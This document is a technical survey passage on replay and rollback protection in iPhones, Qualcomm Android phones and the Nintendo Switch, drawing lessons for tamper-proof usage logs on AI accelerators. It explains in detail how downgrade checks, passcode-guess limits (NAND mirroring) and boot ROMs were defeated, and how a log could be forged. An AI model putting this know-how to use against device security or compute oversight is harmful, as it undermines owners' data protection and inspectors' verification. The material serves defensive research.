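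Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the current procedure, which goes as follows:

1. The phone generates a nonce. The installer sends it to Apple's server with the phone's unique chip number and a list of hashes, one for each part of the new system.
2. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions that Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the chip number, signs the result and sends it back.
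4. The phone verifies Apple's signature and checks that the hashes, chip number and nonce are the right ones.
5. The phone stores the approval and uses it to verify the system at later starts.

Apple can withdraw a version just by changing the list on its server. In 2025, for example, it stopped approving iOS 18 for devices that could run iOS 26. It needs no fuse for this and can't run out of levels, but every installation requires a connection to Apple.

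The phone enforces the approval through its chain of trust. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the boot ROM verifies a bootloader called iBoot, which verifies the core of iOS. If verification fails, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and reinstall the system, which requires a new approval. A failed downgrade therefore usually leaves the phone with a newer version.

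Withdrawing an approval does not affect phones that already run the old version. The reverse engineer amarioguy (2025), in *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser*, found that iBoot generates a new nonce for software that arrives from outside the phone, but uses a nonce stored alongside the approval when it starts software from the phone's own storage. The stored-nonce check alone would also accept a complete copy of the storage made before an update.

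### Replaying saved approvals

The 2009 version of the procedure had no random nonce. Apple's server signed the hashes together with the chip number, which never changes, so an approval for iOS 3.0 stayed valid on that phone forever. Apple could refuse to issue new approvals for 3.0 but could not cancel the ones it had already issued. In *Caching Apple's Signature Server*, saurik called replaying old approvals a "beginner's attack".

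Before Apple stopped approving iOS 3.0, saurik requested and stored approvals for more than 50,000 iPhone 3GS phones. He then built a server that imitated Apple's. Owners directed iTunes to his server, which returned the saved approval, and the phone accepted it. TUAW's *Saurik live chat* (2009) introduced the server that September and noted that it would work even for phones that had not been jailbroken. The collection eventually covered tens of millions of chip numbers. Apple could easily spot a few servers requesting approvals for that many phones, so saurik later had each phone request its own.

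In 2011, iOS 5 added a nonce. In slides for a jailbreaking conference, iH8sn0w (2012), in *Downgrading iOS*, described it as a string of 72 hexadecimal characters, which gives this many possible values:

16^72 ≈ 5 × 10^86

A saved approval would work only if the phone generated the same nonce again. Owners could not forge Apple's signature, so they looked for cases where the phone skipped the nonce check, repeated a nonce or let them choose one.

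| Route | Why a saved approval still worked | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM exploit limera1n | The owner's code ran before the check | iPhone 3GS, iPhone 4 and other devices of that period |
| Starting from iOS 4 | Its loader did not check nonces | Useful only on the iPad 2 |
| Installing the approval as an ordinary file | iOS 5 could be installed without a new approval | iOS 6 closed this route |
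| Approval without a nonce | The phone did not treat a missing nonce as a mismatch | 32-bit devices on iOS 9 |
| Repeated nonce | Some phones generated the same few nonces again and again | Some iPhone 5s and iPad Air devices |
| Chosen nonce | A jailbroken phone let its owner fix the value behind the nonce | Required a jailbreak and compatible firmware in other parts of the phone |

These routes were so limited that a serious error in saurik's collection went unnoticed for months. The approvals that Cydia had requested for iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2 left out some files and could not be used to start a phone. Few owners had a reason to use them, and those who tried often assumed they had made a mistake.

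The first tool to exploit the missing-nonce flaw came out on 2 April 2017 and did not require a jailbreak, according to The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket*.

*Downgrading iOS* (tihmstar, 2016) presented Prometheus, a downgrade method for newer, 64-bit phones. According to The iPhone Wiki's *Prometheus*, tihmstar measured which nonce an iPhone 5s generated most often. While Apple still approved iOS 10.1.1, he requested an approval for that nonce. He could later restart the phone until the nonce came up again and install 10.1.1 with the saved approval. On a jailbroken phone, he could set the nonce directly.

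Apple's procedure lets the phone choose the nonce because the phone has to check that the approval is new. This allowed an owner to choose the nonce instead. A usage log is checked by a remote inspector, who should choose the nonce to be able to tell whether the answer is new.

Apple gradually closed the remaining routes, as turn1pwastaken describes from a downgrade-tool developer's viewpoint in *The unfortunate state of iOS downgrading*. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, requires its own approval with its own nonce. Owners could not set that nonce, so they had to combine an old iOS with the newest Secure Enclave firmware, and an update could make the two incompatible at any time. Starting with the A12 chip in 2018, Apple also used a device key to encrypt the value from which the main nonce was derived. Owners responded by setting the value, reading out the resulting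 nonce and requesting an approval for it.

iOS 16 added a bigger obstacle by putting most of the system's shared libraries into a component called Cryptex1, which also has its own nonce. turn1pwastaken knew of no way to keep that nonce constant across restarts. Installing the newest Cryptex1 with an older iOS usually failed. With the Cryptex1 from iOS 16.3.1, versions 16.0 to 16.1.2 did not start, and 16.2 froze during setup. The note concludes that phones with an A12 or later chip could downgrade only between closely related releases, such as from 16.3.1 to 16.3. Older phones vulnerable to the boot ROM exploit checkm8 were an exception.

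### The security epoch

Apple also has a coarser barrier that does not depend on its server. Each iPhone chip has a number called the security epoch, which works like an anti-rollback counter for the programs in the start-up chain. Apple has raised it far less often than Microsoft raised the Xbox 360's update counter.

The Apple Wiki, which volunteers maintain, describes an example from the second-generation iPod touch. Apple fixed a start-up flaw in the models whose numbers begin with MC, but owners could still have taken control by loading the signed bootloaders from version 2.1.1, which had a different flaw. Apple therefore also raised the epoch on these models, so they would not load the old bootloaders.

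The wiki lists epochs for 11 chips and marks 20 others as unknown. It records an increase for only one, the S5L8920 in the iPhone 3GS, which went from 1 to 2 and then to 4. Other chips have values as high as 17, but a new chip can start at any number, so a high value doesn't show how many increases there were. A start-up message from 2025 on Apple's security research site has a field labelled SCEP, presumably the security epoch, with a value of 1. The known increases are few and early, but there may have been others because so many values are missing.

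It is not entirely clear how much of this mechanism is in fuses. The iPhone Wiki's *Security Fusings* states that on chips before the A7, Apple sets the epoch on phones fused for sale but not on those fused for development, which suggests that fuses hold the chip's epoch number. This fits Amarioguy's analysis, in which iBoot first reads the fuses and some hardware settings, then compares the epoch and other properties with those in the signed approval. Code in the boot ROM and iBoot makes the comparison.

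It is unclear whether Apple can raise the epoch on a phone it has already sold. The increases on the iPhone 3GS chip may have applied only to new production runs. If so, the epoch would be a factory setting that keeps old loaders off newer hardware, and updates would not raise it the way they raise the fuse count in an Xbox 360.

### Copying the iPhone 5c's memory

The iPhone's limit on passcode guesses depends on a count of recent failures. After five wrong guesses the phone imposes a delay of about five seconds, then delays of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes. The owner can also set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The phone combines the passcode with a secret device key that never leaves its processor, so an attacker has to make every guess on that phone and can't avoid the limit by using a faster computer.

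The iPhone 5c kept its count of wrong passcode guesses in ordinary flash memory. In December 2015 the FBI recovered a terrorist suspect's 5c, which led to a dispute over whether Apple had to help unlock it. Several experts proposed copying the flash chip and restoring the copy after each set of guesses to reset the count, a method known as NAND mirroring. The FBI's director, James Comey, said in March 2016 that it "doesn't work". Six months later, Skorobogatov (2016) showed in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* that the method worked.

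Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, bought used iPhones on eBay. Apple had soldered and glued the flash chip to the circuit board, so removing it risked damaging the chip or the board. He put the chip on a connector so that he could move it between the phone and a test board. He recorded the signals between the processor and the chip and worked out Apple's undocumented commands. Copying the chip's 8 gigabytes took about 80 minutes.

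In his first method he kept using the original chip:

1. He started the phone, which took about 35 seconds, and entered six wrong passcodes.
2. He switched the phone off and moved the flash chip to the test board.
3. Software on a laptop found the blocks that had changed and restored them from the copy, which took 30 to 60 seconds.
4. He returned the chip to the phone, which again allowed six guesses before the one-minute delay.

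A full cycle took about 90 seconds. To speed it up, he tried to duplicate the chip, but the phone would not start with a plain copy. The original had hidden pages outside the normal address range, which the processor reached through short bursts of very fast data concealed within slower commands. After he copied these pages too, a duplicate worked as well as the original. With several duplicates, an attacker can restore some while using another, which cuts the cycle to 45 seconds.

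Skorobogatov demonstrated the cycle but did not search through a complete set of passcodes. The longest possible search follows from the number of passcodes, divided by six and multiplied by the time per cycle:

| Passcode | Cycles | One chip, 90 seconds per cycle | Prepared duplicates, 45 seconds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 1,667 | 42 hours | 21 hours |
| 6 digits | 166,667 | 174 days | 87 days |

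An average search would take half as long. A single chip could not survive the six-digit search, because this type of flash withstands only a few thousand rewrites. At 3,000 rewrites per chip, an attacker would need about 56 chips. A device that imitates the flash chip would avoid the wear. Skorobogatov and Kuhn, in *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, estimated that such a device, combined with automatic passcode entry, would reduce the search time to about 10 hours for four digits and less than two months for six.

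The parts cost less than $100. Most of the effort went into learning how the phone communicated with its flash memory. Apple's hidden pages only delayed the attack, because anyone who understood them could copy them like any other page.

Encrypting the data on the flash chip did not help, because the phone's own processor decrypted the restored copy. The processor kept no number of its own to check whether the copy was old. In the 2026 laptop study, the two AMD desktops without a flash counter had the same gap.

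Skorobogatov recommended a challenge-response exchange between processor and memory to prevent replays. This protects the count only if the attacker can't run code that ignores the count. In 2013, before Apple introduced the Secure Enclave, the security company Trail of Bits used a boot ROM exploit to guess passcodes, according to its article *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019).

### Replay protection in the Secure Enclave

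The Secure Enclave first appeared in the iPhone 5s. It has its own boot ROM and operating system, and Apple designed it to protect secrets even if an attacker controls the main part of iOS. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how the company changed the Enclave's memory and storage over several chip generations.

| iPhone chip | Secure Enclave's working memory | Long-term storage for the Secure Enclave |
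|---|---|---|
| A8 to A10 | Encrypted and authenticated | Simple rewritable memory chip (EEPROM) |
| A11 | Replay protection added | EEPROM |
| A12 and A13, devices released before autumn 2020 | As in the A11 | First-generation Secure Storage Component |
| A12 and A13, devices released from autumn 2020, and all with the A14 or later | As in the A11 | Second generation, with counter lockboxes |

The Secure Enclave's working memory needs protection because it lies outside the Enclave, in a region of the device's main memory. The Enclave encrypts each block and stores an authentication tag with it. An attacker who changes a block can't compute a matching tag, but the tag alone doesn't stop a replay, in which the attacker puts back an old block with its old tag, because the two still match. Grimdoomer's replay against the Xbox 360 was easier because the memory it targeted was encrypted but had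 no tags.

From the A11 on, each block also has an anti-replay value, which changes at every write and is used to compute the tag. There are too many of these values to keep inside the Secure Enclave, so it arranges them in a tree in which each level authenticates the one below, and only the top has to be in its internal memory. Each write updates the path from the block to the top of the tree, and each read verifies that path. If an old block is put back in memory, the values no longer match, and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

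This protects data only while the phone is on. Its encryption keys change at every start, so a count that must survive a restart has to be kept in long-term storage. The EEPROM chip has its own connection to the Secure Enclave, and software on the main processor can't reach the chip. But the chip has no security features, and Apple acknowledges that only the physical connection keeps others from using it.

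The Secure Storage Component that replaced it is a small security chip with its own permanent code, random number generator, device key and tamper detection. It communicates with the Secure Enclave over an encrypted, authenticated link. Apple also uses this storage to invalidate old data after events such as a passcode change or the removal of a payment card.

### How a counter lockbox works

In autumn 2020 Apple introduced a second generation of this chip, which can hold counter lockboxes. MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021) called it unusual for Apple to change a chip's hardware mid-production. The article suggested that Apple was responding to devices such as GrayKey, which use software flaws to guess passcodes without limit. Apple's security guide (2026) still lists the second generation for every iPhone chip from the A14 to the A18.

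A lockbox protects a secret that the phone needs to decrypt its owner's data. The Secure Enclave first combines the passcode p with its device key U to produce a value e. The storage chip then generates a random number r, called a salt, and combines it with e and its own device key S. From these it derives a verifier v and the secret k:

- e = f(p, U)
- (v, k) = g(e, S, r)

The lockbox stores r, v, a counter c that starts at 0, and a maximum number of attempts m. It does not store the passcode or the secret k. When someone enters a passcode, the following happens:

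1. The Secure Enclave computes e from the passcode and sends it to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip raises c by 1 before it checks anything.
3. If c is now greater than m, the chip erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise it computes v and k again. If the new v matches the stored one, it returns k and resets c to 0. If not, c keeps its higher value.

The chip raises the counter before it checks each guess, so an attacker cannot avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong guess.

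The lockbox also fixes the weakness that Werling and colleagues found in laptops with AMD processors, where a circuit discarded each counter increment and reported success. In a lockbox, the same request raises the counter and retrieves the secret, so an attacker who blocks it doesn't get the secret. The attacker also can't fake a reply without knowing k.

Restoring the phone's flash no longer helps an attacker, because the count is not stored there. Replacing the storage chip does not help either, since the new chip would have a different key S and no copy of r. Once the original chip has erased r, even the correct passcode can't reproduce k. With a limit of ten attempts, someone guessing at random has a 0.1% chance of finding a four-digit passcode and a 0.001% chance of finding a six-digit one. To do better, an attacker would have to break into the Secure Enclave or the storage chip, or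 find a flaw in the link between them.

A log counter could use the same order of steps, with the accelerator receiving something it needs for a job only after the counter has gone up. The counter would have to be different, because a lockbox counter has only 8 bits and returns to zero after every correct passcode. The penalty would also have to change, because an accelerator's owner may welcome a blank log. Erasure would deter the owner only if it also destroyed something they needed, such as the key the accelerator uses to prove its identity to an inspector.

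## Rollback fuses in Qualcomm phones, up to the OnePlus updates of January 2026

Many Android phones use Qualcomm processors, which have rollback fuses similar to those in the Xbox 360. Qualcomm lets each phone maker decide whether to use them, and for years many makers did not. Xiaomi introduced rollback protection in 2018 and OnePlus in January 2026. Both times, some phones no longer started after their owners went back to older software.

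### What the fuses check

Qualcomm calls its fuse memory QFPROM. In *Defusing the Qualcomm Dragon*, Thomas described it on the Snapdragon S4 Pro as an undocumented 16-kilobyte bank of fuses for keys and settings. Qualcomm's *Set the QFPROM fuses* now gives part of the layout for several newer chips, including a hash of the device maker's public key and four switches for rollback protection. The switches cover the bootloaders, the programs in the processor's secure area, the firmware of auxiliary processors, and the modem. The device maker has to burn a switch to turn on protection for the software it covers.

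Kannisto (2024), in *Secure Boot and Image Authentication*, describes how recent Qualcomm chips start:

1. The boot ROM loads two programs from storage. One is firmware for a security processor called the Trust Management Engine, and the other is the second-stage bootloader.
2. The Trust Management Engine checks both programs before they run.
3. The second-stage bootloader sets up the main memory and loads everything else, including the secure operating system and Android's own bootloader. It asks the Trust Management Engine to check the images.

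Each image includes signed metadata that specifies its purpose, the chips that may run it, and its anti-rollback version number. On older chips, the boot ROM and the second-stage bootloader compared this number with the fuses. On newer chips, the Trust Management Engine presumably does this, since it authenticates images and manages the fuses.

The chip should burn the new value only after the new software has run successfully. *System, Device and Method for Anti-Rollback Protection*, a 2017 Qualcomm patent application by Karaginides, Guo and colleagues, describes the risk of burning the fuses while checking an update. If the update then crashed, the previous version would already be invalid, and the device would have to fall back on its factory software. The application instead proposes running the update on trial. If it works, the device makes it the current version, restarts and burns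 the fuses. If it fails, the device returns to the old version, which the fuses still allow. A log counter needs the opposite order, with the count going up before the job starts.

### Why a refused bootloader leaves the phone dead

If a phone rejects a late stage of its software, it can still show a warning and accept replacement software over USB, because the programs that handle these tasks have already started. If the chip rejects the second-stage bootloader, none of those programs run. The boot ROM has only enough code to load and check the next program, so the screen stays dark. Owners call such a phone hard-bricked.

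The only remaining option is emergency download mode (EDL), a repair mode in the boot ROM. A computer sends the phone a small program called a programmer, which can rewrite the phone's storage. The phone's maker has to sign the programmer, so owners can't write their own and depend on official or leaked copies.

Android has a separate rollback index, which the phone keeps in protected storage instead of fuses. According to XDA Developers' *Xiaomi’s Anti-Rollback Protection Explained*, Google added it in Android 8.0 and required it on phones that launched with Android 9. Unlocking the bootloader disables the index, along with the signature checks on Android itself. The version fuses still apply because the chip checks them earlier in the boot process.

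Samsung's Knox fuse is a single bit that burns when an owner unlocks the bootloader. It does not compare versions, and the phone normally keeps working after it burns. In effect, it is a usage log that holds one entry, and the owner can't erase that entry without replacing the main circuit board.

### Xiaomi's rollout in 2018

In July 2018 Xiaomi released a test version of its MIUI 10 system for eight models. Owners of one of them, the Redmi Note 5 Pro, found that their phones no longer started after they returned to the stable MIUI 9. XDA Developers trace the downgrade protection to build 8.7.5 and say that Xiaomi had not told users beforehand. A notice on Xiaomi's forum, quoted by Gadgets 360, gave the first build as 8.7.6 and warned that a downgraded phone "will be bricked". XDA Developers' account does not mention fuses, but owners could not turn the protection off, which suggests that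 it used them.

Xiaomi's official installation tools compared the numbers first and rejected an older build without harming the phone. Nearly all the dead phones had been downgraded with TWRP, a volunteer-made recovery program that wrote the old files without this check. Service centres could revive these phones through EDL, but owners could not because Xiaomi had recently restricted that mode to authorised accounts.

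Xiaomi also had a commercial reason for these restrictions. Unofficial retailers bought cheap phones in China, replaced the software and sold them abroad, sometimes with adware or malware added. Buyers blamed Xiaomi for the resulting faults. Rollback protection stopped such retailers from exploiting flaws in old versions of the software.

Google was more open about a similar change. Its Android 13 update for the Pixel 6, which has a Google processor, also blocked users from going back to the old bootloader because of a security flaw. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* notes that Google announced this when it released the update.

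### The OnePlus updates

In January 2026 AdaUnlocked, a member of the XDA forum, warned that new versions of ColorOS, the operating system on OnePlus phones in China, burned a rollback fuse. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported the warning on 19 January and listed builds ending in .500, .501 and .503. Burning the fuse raised the count from 0 to 1, so any bootloader numbered 0 would no longer start.

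The newer build burns the fuse, and the phone then rejects the older one. Some reports reversed cause and effect, including one from 9to5Google, which wrote that installing older software trips the fuse.

The table compares the first reports with the version numbers that volunteers read from OnePlus's files, as listed in DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware*.

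| Model | Build first reported to burn the fuse | Number in the files on 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 | ColorOS 16.0.3.501 | 1 in all regions listed |
| OnePlus 13T | ColorOS 16.0.3.501 | Not listed |
| OnePlus 15 | ColorOS 16.0.3.503 | 0 in all regions listed |
| Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro | ColorOS 16.0.3.500 | Not listed |
| OnePlus 12 | None at first | 1 in all regions listed |

The files contradict the early reports about the OnePlus 15, even for the build that reportedly burned its fuse. The reports may have been wrong, or the number may have been stored where the volunteers' tools did not look. A firmware archive's guide, danielspringer.at's *What ARB 1 means*, warns that those tools may miss some makers' versions of the protection. For the OnePlus 12 and 13, the files show that the change also reached OxygenOS, the system OnePlus uses outside China.

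Repair tools that had worked for years now failed. The unofficial EDL tools relied on older programmers and firmware, which were probably numbered 0, so the chip would have rejected them. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* says the tools failed because software can't repair a change in hardware. Software can't restore the fuse, but the phone needs only a bootloader with a high enough number.

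The reported remedy was a new main circuit board, which comes with a new processor and unburned fuses. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions a OnePlus 13 owner who had to get one. Replacing only the flash chip would not help, because the count is in the processor. A service centre with a programmer and bootloader numbered 1 should be able to revive the original board, as Xiaomi's centres did, so the owner probably needed a new board only because they lacked the right signed files.

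### How a "temporary" burn is possible

OnePlus responded on 27 January. In Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. It told customers who wanted to downgrade before then to contact its after-sales service. The statement referred to builds numbered 16.0.2.50x, while the builds in all the earlier reports were numbered 16.0.3.50x. OnePlus confirmed that the statement also applied to OxygenOS.

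No update can restore a burned fuse, but the maker can raise the number on older software. Suppose a phone's fuse count is 1 and its owner wants to return to Android 15, whose bootloader is numbered 0. OnePlus can combine Android 15 with a repaired bootloader, give that bootloader the number 1 and sign it. The phone accepts the package because the bootloader's number equals the fuse count. The repaired bootloader keeps the old security hole closed, although any flaws in Android 15 itself come back.

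OnePlus seems to have done this. DroidWin's list of builds that burn the fuse includes 15.0.0.862, a version of Android 15. If the list is right, that build has a bootloader numbered 1, so it is safe for phones with a burned fuse. DroidWin also reported that OnePlus had withdrawn its official downgrade packages and then gradually started releasing them again. Those packages would need a bootloader numbered 1 to work on updated phones.

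Later updates kept the anti-rollback number at 1. In *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a discussion on the forum of the Android variant iodéOS, users found that number in builds 16.0.5.701 and 16.0.7.201. One user explained that iodéOS was safe to install because its developers had based it on matching firmware. OnePlus could therefore allow downgrades again, but only to packages that it or others had prepared for the new number.

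Re-signing old firmware is a legitimate service that only the maker can perform, but any owner who had extracted a chip's device key could forge a usage log by re-signing an old one.

### Attacks on Qualcomm's boot chain

The published attacks on Qualcomm phones do not come close to defeating the fuses on the models that OnePlus updated. In *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (2)*, Hay and Hadad (2018) used leaked programmers to write an old, genuine bootloader to a OnePlus 3T. The old bootloader accepted two hidden commands that the newer one rejected, and those commands let an attacker bypass secure boot. Hay and Hadad also downgraded a Motorola phone and gained lasting control of its system, though Google could not reproduce that result. Burned fuses would have blocked both attacks, but the phone makers had not used them.

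Hay and Hadad unlocked several Xiaomi phones without using an old bootloader. An ordinary part of each phone's storage held a record of whether the bootloader was locked, and changing that record unlocked the phone without erasing its data. The change only unlocks the phone and does not affect which bootloaders the chip accepts.

A flaw that became public in March 2026 also does not bypass the fuse check. Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* explains that on phones released with Android 16, Qualcomm's Android bootloader loads another program from storage, checking its type but not who made it. Owners combined this with two other flaws to run their own program, which marked the phone as unlocked. The method worked on the Xiaomi 17 series and two related models, all with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. The flaw takes effect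 only after the chip has checked the second-stage bootloader, so an unlocked phone with a fuse count of 1 would still reject a second-stage bootloader numbered 0.

A flaw in the boot ROM itself is more serious. Kozlov and Anufrienko found one in the protocol through which EDL receives a programmer (*Qualcomm BootROM*, 2026). The boot ROM checks the incoming data incorrectly, so a connected computer can write any value to any memory address and run its own code before the phone checks any signature. Kaspersky ICS CERT lists seven affected chip series in *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) and says the attacker needs physical access. Three of the series are older phone processors (the Snapdragon 210, 410 and 617), and the others are mainly modems.

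On these chips, the flaw lets an attacker bypass the fuse check without changing the fuses, because the attacker's code can start any software. The researchers took control of a modem chip but did not demonstrate a firmware downgrade. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) adds that they could not confirm that malicious code would survive a complete power loss, so an owner might have to repeat the attack at every start. Qualcomm can't repair chips it has already sold, and the researchers recommend in their slides that the chips be replaced.

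Others may have known about the flaw much earlier. A social-media post archived by the vulnerability database CIRCL claims that police forensic tools had exploited these boot ROMs for nine years without outsiders knowing how. Newer chips may also be vulnerable. OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker that includes machine-written text, reports that an experiment confirmed the flaw on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, but this needs better evidence.

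Kozlov and Anufrienko also made the modem chip misread its fuses. When they reset the clock of the block that holds the fuse values, the block's internal counter stopped, and the last value read appeared in place of all the others. They used this to turn on a debugging port that burned fuses had disabled. The same trick might make a rollback count look lower, but they did not try this, and they already controlled the chip. Such a misreading would be a serious problem for a log counter because software alone could cause it, without disturbing the chip's voltage.

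### Weighing security against the owner's wish to go back

The OnePlus 3T is good evidence that phones need version fuses. Without them, anyone with a USB cable and a leaked programmer could undo OnePlus's bootloader repairs. An unconfirmed report gave a similar reason for the 2026 change, a flaw that let thieves wipe stolen phones and sell them in working order. DroidWin objected that only 1 or 2 percent of owners use EDL tools, so the change burdened everyone to stop a few. But that percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because a thief can use the tools on anyone's phone.

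Owners mainly complain that they lose a way to undo a bad update. Android Authority called downgrading a "safety net" for updates that drain the battery or remove a feature. The concern was realistic for the OnePlus 13, whose Android 16 update had known faults. According to DroidWin's *Downgrade OnePlus from Android 16 to 15/OxygenOS 16 to 15*, the phone could restart when its owner answered a call with a Bluetooth headset, and the camera could crash in macro mode.

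The fuse is easier to defend than the way OnePlus introduced it. The company could have announced the change, as Google did, and prepared re-signed downgrade packages in advance. An installer that compared the version numbers before writing anything would also have prevented many of the dead phones without weakening security. Instead, owners had to work out for themselves which builds were safe, and some of the advice they received was bad. In *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, a discussion on the forum of the Android variant /e/OS, one user recommended comparing security patch dates, although the chip compares only the version numbers.

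## 2017 to 2026: boot ROM exploits over USB on the Switch and the iPhone

Nintendo's Switch, released in March 2017, burns fuses during updates, as the Xbox 360 did. In April 2018, hackers published a flaw in its boot ROM that let anyone with a USB cable run their own code before the console counted its fuses. Two similar flaws, published in 2019 and 2026, together affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. All of these attacks took control of the processor before it reached the version check, without changing any fuses.

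### How the Switch counts its fuses

The Switch has a Tegra X1 processor from NVIDIA. Its boot ROM verifies and starts a first bootloader, which comes with each firmware release and expects a certain number of burned fuses. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, part of a volunteer-written reference on the console, describes how this bootloader compares the expected number, e, with the number actually burned, b:

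- If b is greater than e, it halts.
- If b equals e, it continues.
- If b is less than e, it burns the missing fuses and restarts the console.

The table gives some of the expected numbers.

| System version | Consoles sold to the public | Developers' consoles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0.0 to 2.3.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.0.1 to 3.0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 6.2.0 | 8 | 1 |
| 10.0.0 to 10.2.0 | 13 | 1 |
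| 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 | 19 | 1 |
| 20.0.0 to 20.5.0 | 21 | 1 |
| 21.0.0 to 21.1.0 | 22 | 1 |

If the owner of a Switch running version 21.0.0 writes version 10.0.0 back to its storage, the old bootloader counts 22 burned fuses instead of the expected 13 and halts. The check that blocks the downgrade is part of the old software. This works because even version 1.0.0 includes an expected count and the owner can't edit the bootloader without breaking its signature. On the slim Xbox 360, by contrast, Microsoft had signed an early loader with no fuse check, and owners could keep using it.

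Nintendo does not burn a fuse with every release. The expected number of burned fuses is 19 for all versions from 17.0.0 to 18.1.0, so the fuses don't stop an owner from moving back and forth among them. Some small releases, such as 3.0.1 and 6.2.0, did raise the number. Developers' consoles have needed only one burned fuse since version 3.0.0, presumably because developers have to test their games on different versions.

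The bootloader also checks that a burn worked. After burning, it turns fuse programming off, writes a marker to a register and forces a restart. At the next start it counts the fuses again and continues only if the count is correct. If an owner blocked the burn, as some Xbox 360 owners did by removing a resistor, the console would therefore not start.

### Thirty-two fuses or sixty-four

Accounts of the Switch disagree about how many fuses it has for this purpose. jonlu.ca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (2018) gives 32. The processor has 256 fuse bits for the device maker's own use, divided into eight words, and the article assigns one of those words to the count:

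256 / 8 = 32

switch.hacks.guide's *FAQ*, from a guide for Switch owners, gives 64. Switchbrew's description explains both figures. Nintendo set aside two 32-bit words, or 64 bits. The bootloader writes to both words when it burns fuses, but its downgrade check reads only one of them, so the check as described can count to 32. Switchbrew does not specify whether the two words receive the same value. If Nintendo has kept the other word free, a future bootloader could read both and count to 64. The processor also stores a spare copy of each of these bits, which brings the number of physical fuses to 128.

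The number rose by 21 to 22 between March 2017 and January 2026, an average of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit of 32 in about four more years. Nintendo had reached version 23.0.1 by 30 September 2026, so the current number may already be higher than 22.

### The flaw in the recovery mode

Until 2018, getting around the fuse count looked difficult. An early ReSwitched FAQ, hosted by Qyriad, called both known methods hard problems. One of them, running code before the check, turned out to be easy because of a flaw in the boot ROM.

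Every Tegra device, including those sold to the public, has a recovery mode in which the boot ROM accepts a small repair program over USB. The mode starts automatically when the processor can't find a valid bootloader, and an owner can also force it from outside the console. The repair program needs a valid signature, but the boot ROM checks it only after receiving the whole program.

In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a report for ReSwitched, Temkin (2018) described a flaw in how the boot ROM handles ordinary USB requests while it waits for the program. Temkin named the exploit Fusée Gelée, and the flaw later received the identifier CVE-2018-6242.

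A computer can ask any USB device for its status. The request includes the length of the longest answer the computer will accept, in a 16-bit field, so the highest possible value is 65,535 bytes. The status itself takes up only 2 bytes. A correct device sends the smaller of the two amounts:

min(2, 65,535) = 2

The boot ROM did this for most requests. For three kinds, however, it set the length of its answer to whatever the computer had asked for, and copied that many bytes into a buffer before sending them. The excess did its damage as follows:

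1. The attacker's computer sends most of a repair program, which the boot ROM stores without having checked it. This storage area lies directly after the stack, where the processor keeps temporary values and the addresses to which it will return after finishing each function.
2. The computer asks for a status with a very long answer.
3. The boot ROM starts copying from the 2-byte status, which is on the stack, and carries on into the attacker's data.
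4. The copy overruns the buffer and reaches the stack, replacing the return addresses with values the attacker has chosen.
5. The current function ends, and the processor jumps to the attacker's program.

The stack ended 28 kilobytes after the start of the nearer buffer, so a 64-kilobyte copy could easily reach it. The boot ROM had none of the usual defences against such an overrun. It did not place a test value on the stack to reveal overwriting, prevent data from running as code, or vary the position of programs in memory. Temkin suggested that the designers had left these defences out to keep the code simple and save space.

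At this point the boot ROM has not yet hidden the processor's private key, which is also stored in fuses, so the attacker's program can read it. The exploit therefore lets an attacker run code before the check and extract the device key, which are two of the six routes of attack.

### Disclosure, and a repair that a fuse prevented

At least two groups found the flaw independently. ReSwitched planned to publish it on 15 June 2018, or sooner if someone else released an exploit. It was concerned about Team Xecuter, the modchip maker that had attacked the Xbox 360's fuse check and had announced a product for the Switch. Temkin argued that early publication would at least let owners judge their own risk.

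The hacking group fail0verflow had reported the same flaw to Google, since many Android devices used Tegra chips, and had set a 90-day deadline of 25 April 2018. Somebody leaked the flaw two days earlier. The group released its own exploit and a way to run Linux on the console in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. It said that the flaw was so obvious that several people had already found it, and that the boot ROM had many others.

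All of the roughly 15 million Switch consoles then in existence were vulnerable, according to jonlu.ca. Temkin believed the flaw affected every Tegra chip before the T186, also known as the X2.

The Tegra's boot ROM is easier to correct than most, because the chip can store small patches in fuses and substitute them for individual instructions as the boot ROM runs. The original Switch shipped with twelve of these patches, and one more would have been enough to limit the length of USB responses. But when Nintendo finished each console, it burned another fuse that permanently blocked access to the fuses holding the patches. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for consoles already sold, and Nintendo could repair the flaw only in new ones.

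That production fuse worked as intended, since it also kept owners from adding corrections of their own.

### Why owners stopped caring about the count

The boot ROM exploit gave owners full control on every firmware version, so they no longer needed an old version with a flaw. ReSwitched told them that they could now bypass the fuse check, but that downgrading was of little use when they already had the highest level of access.

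The fuse count still made a downgraded console less convenient. The owner had to use the exploit at every start, because Nintendo's bootloader would find too many burned fuses and halt. According to ReSwitched, the console also would not wake from sleep, because it checked the fuses again on waking. An owner could tolerate both problems, but neither arose on a console running the newest version.

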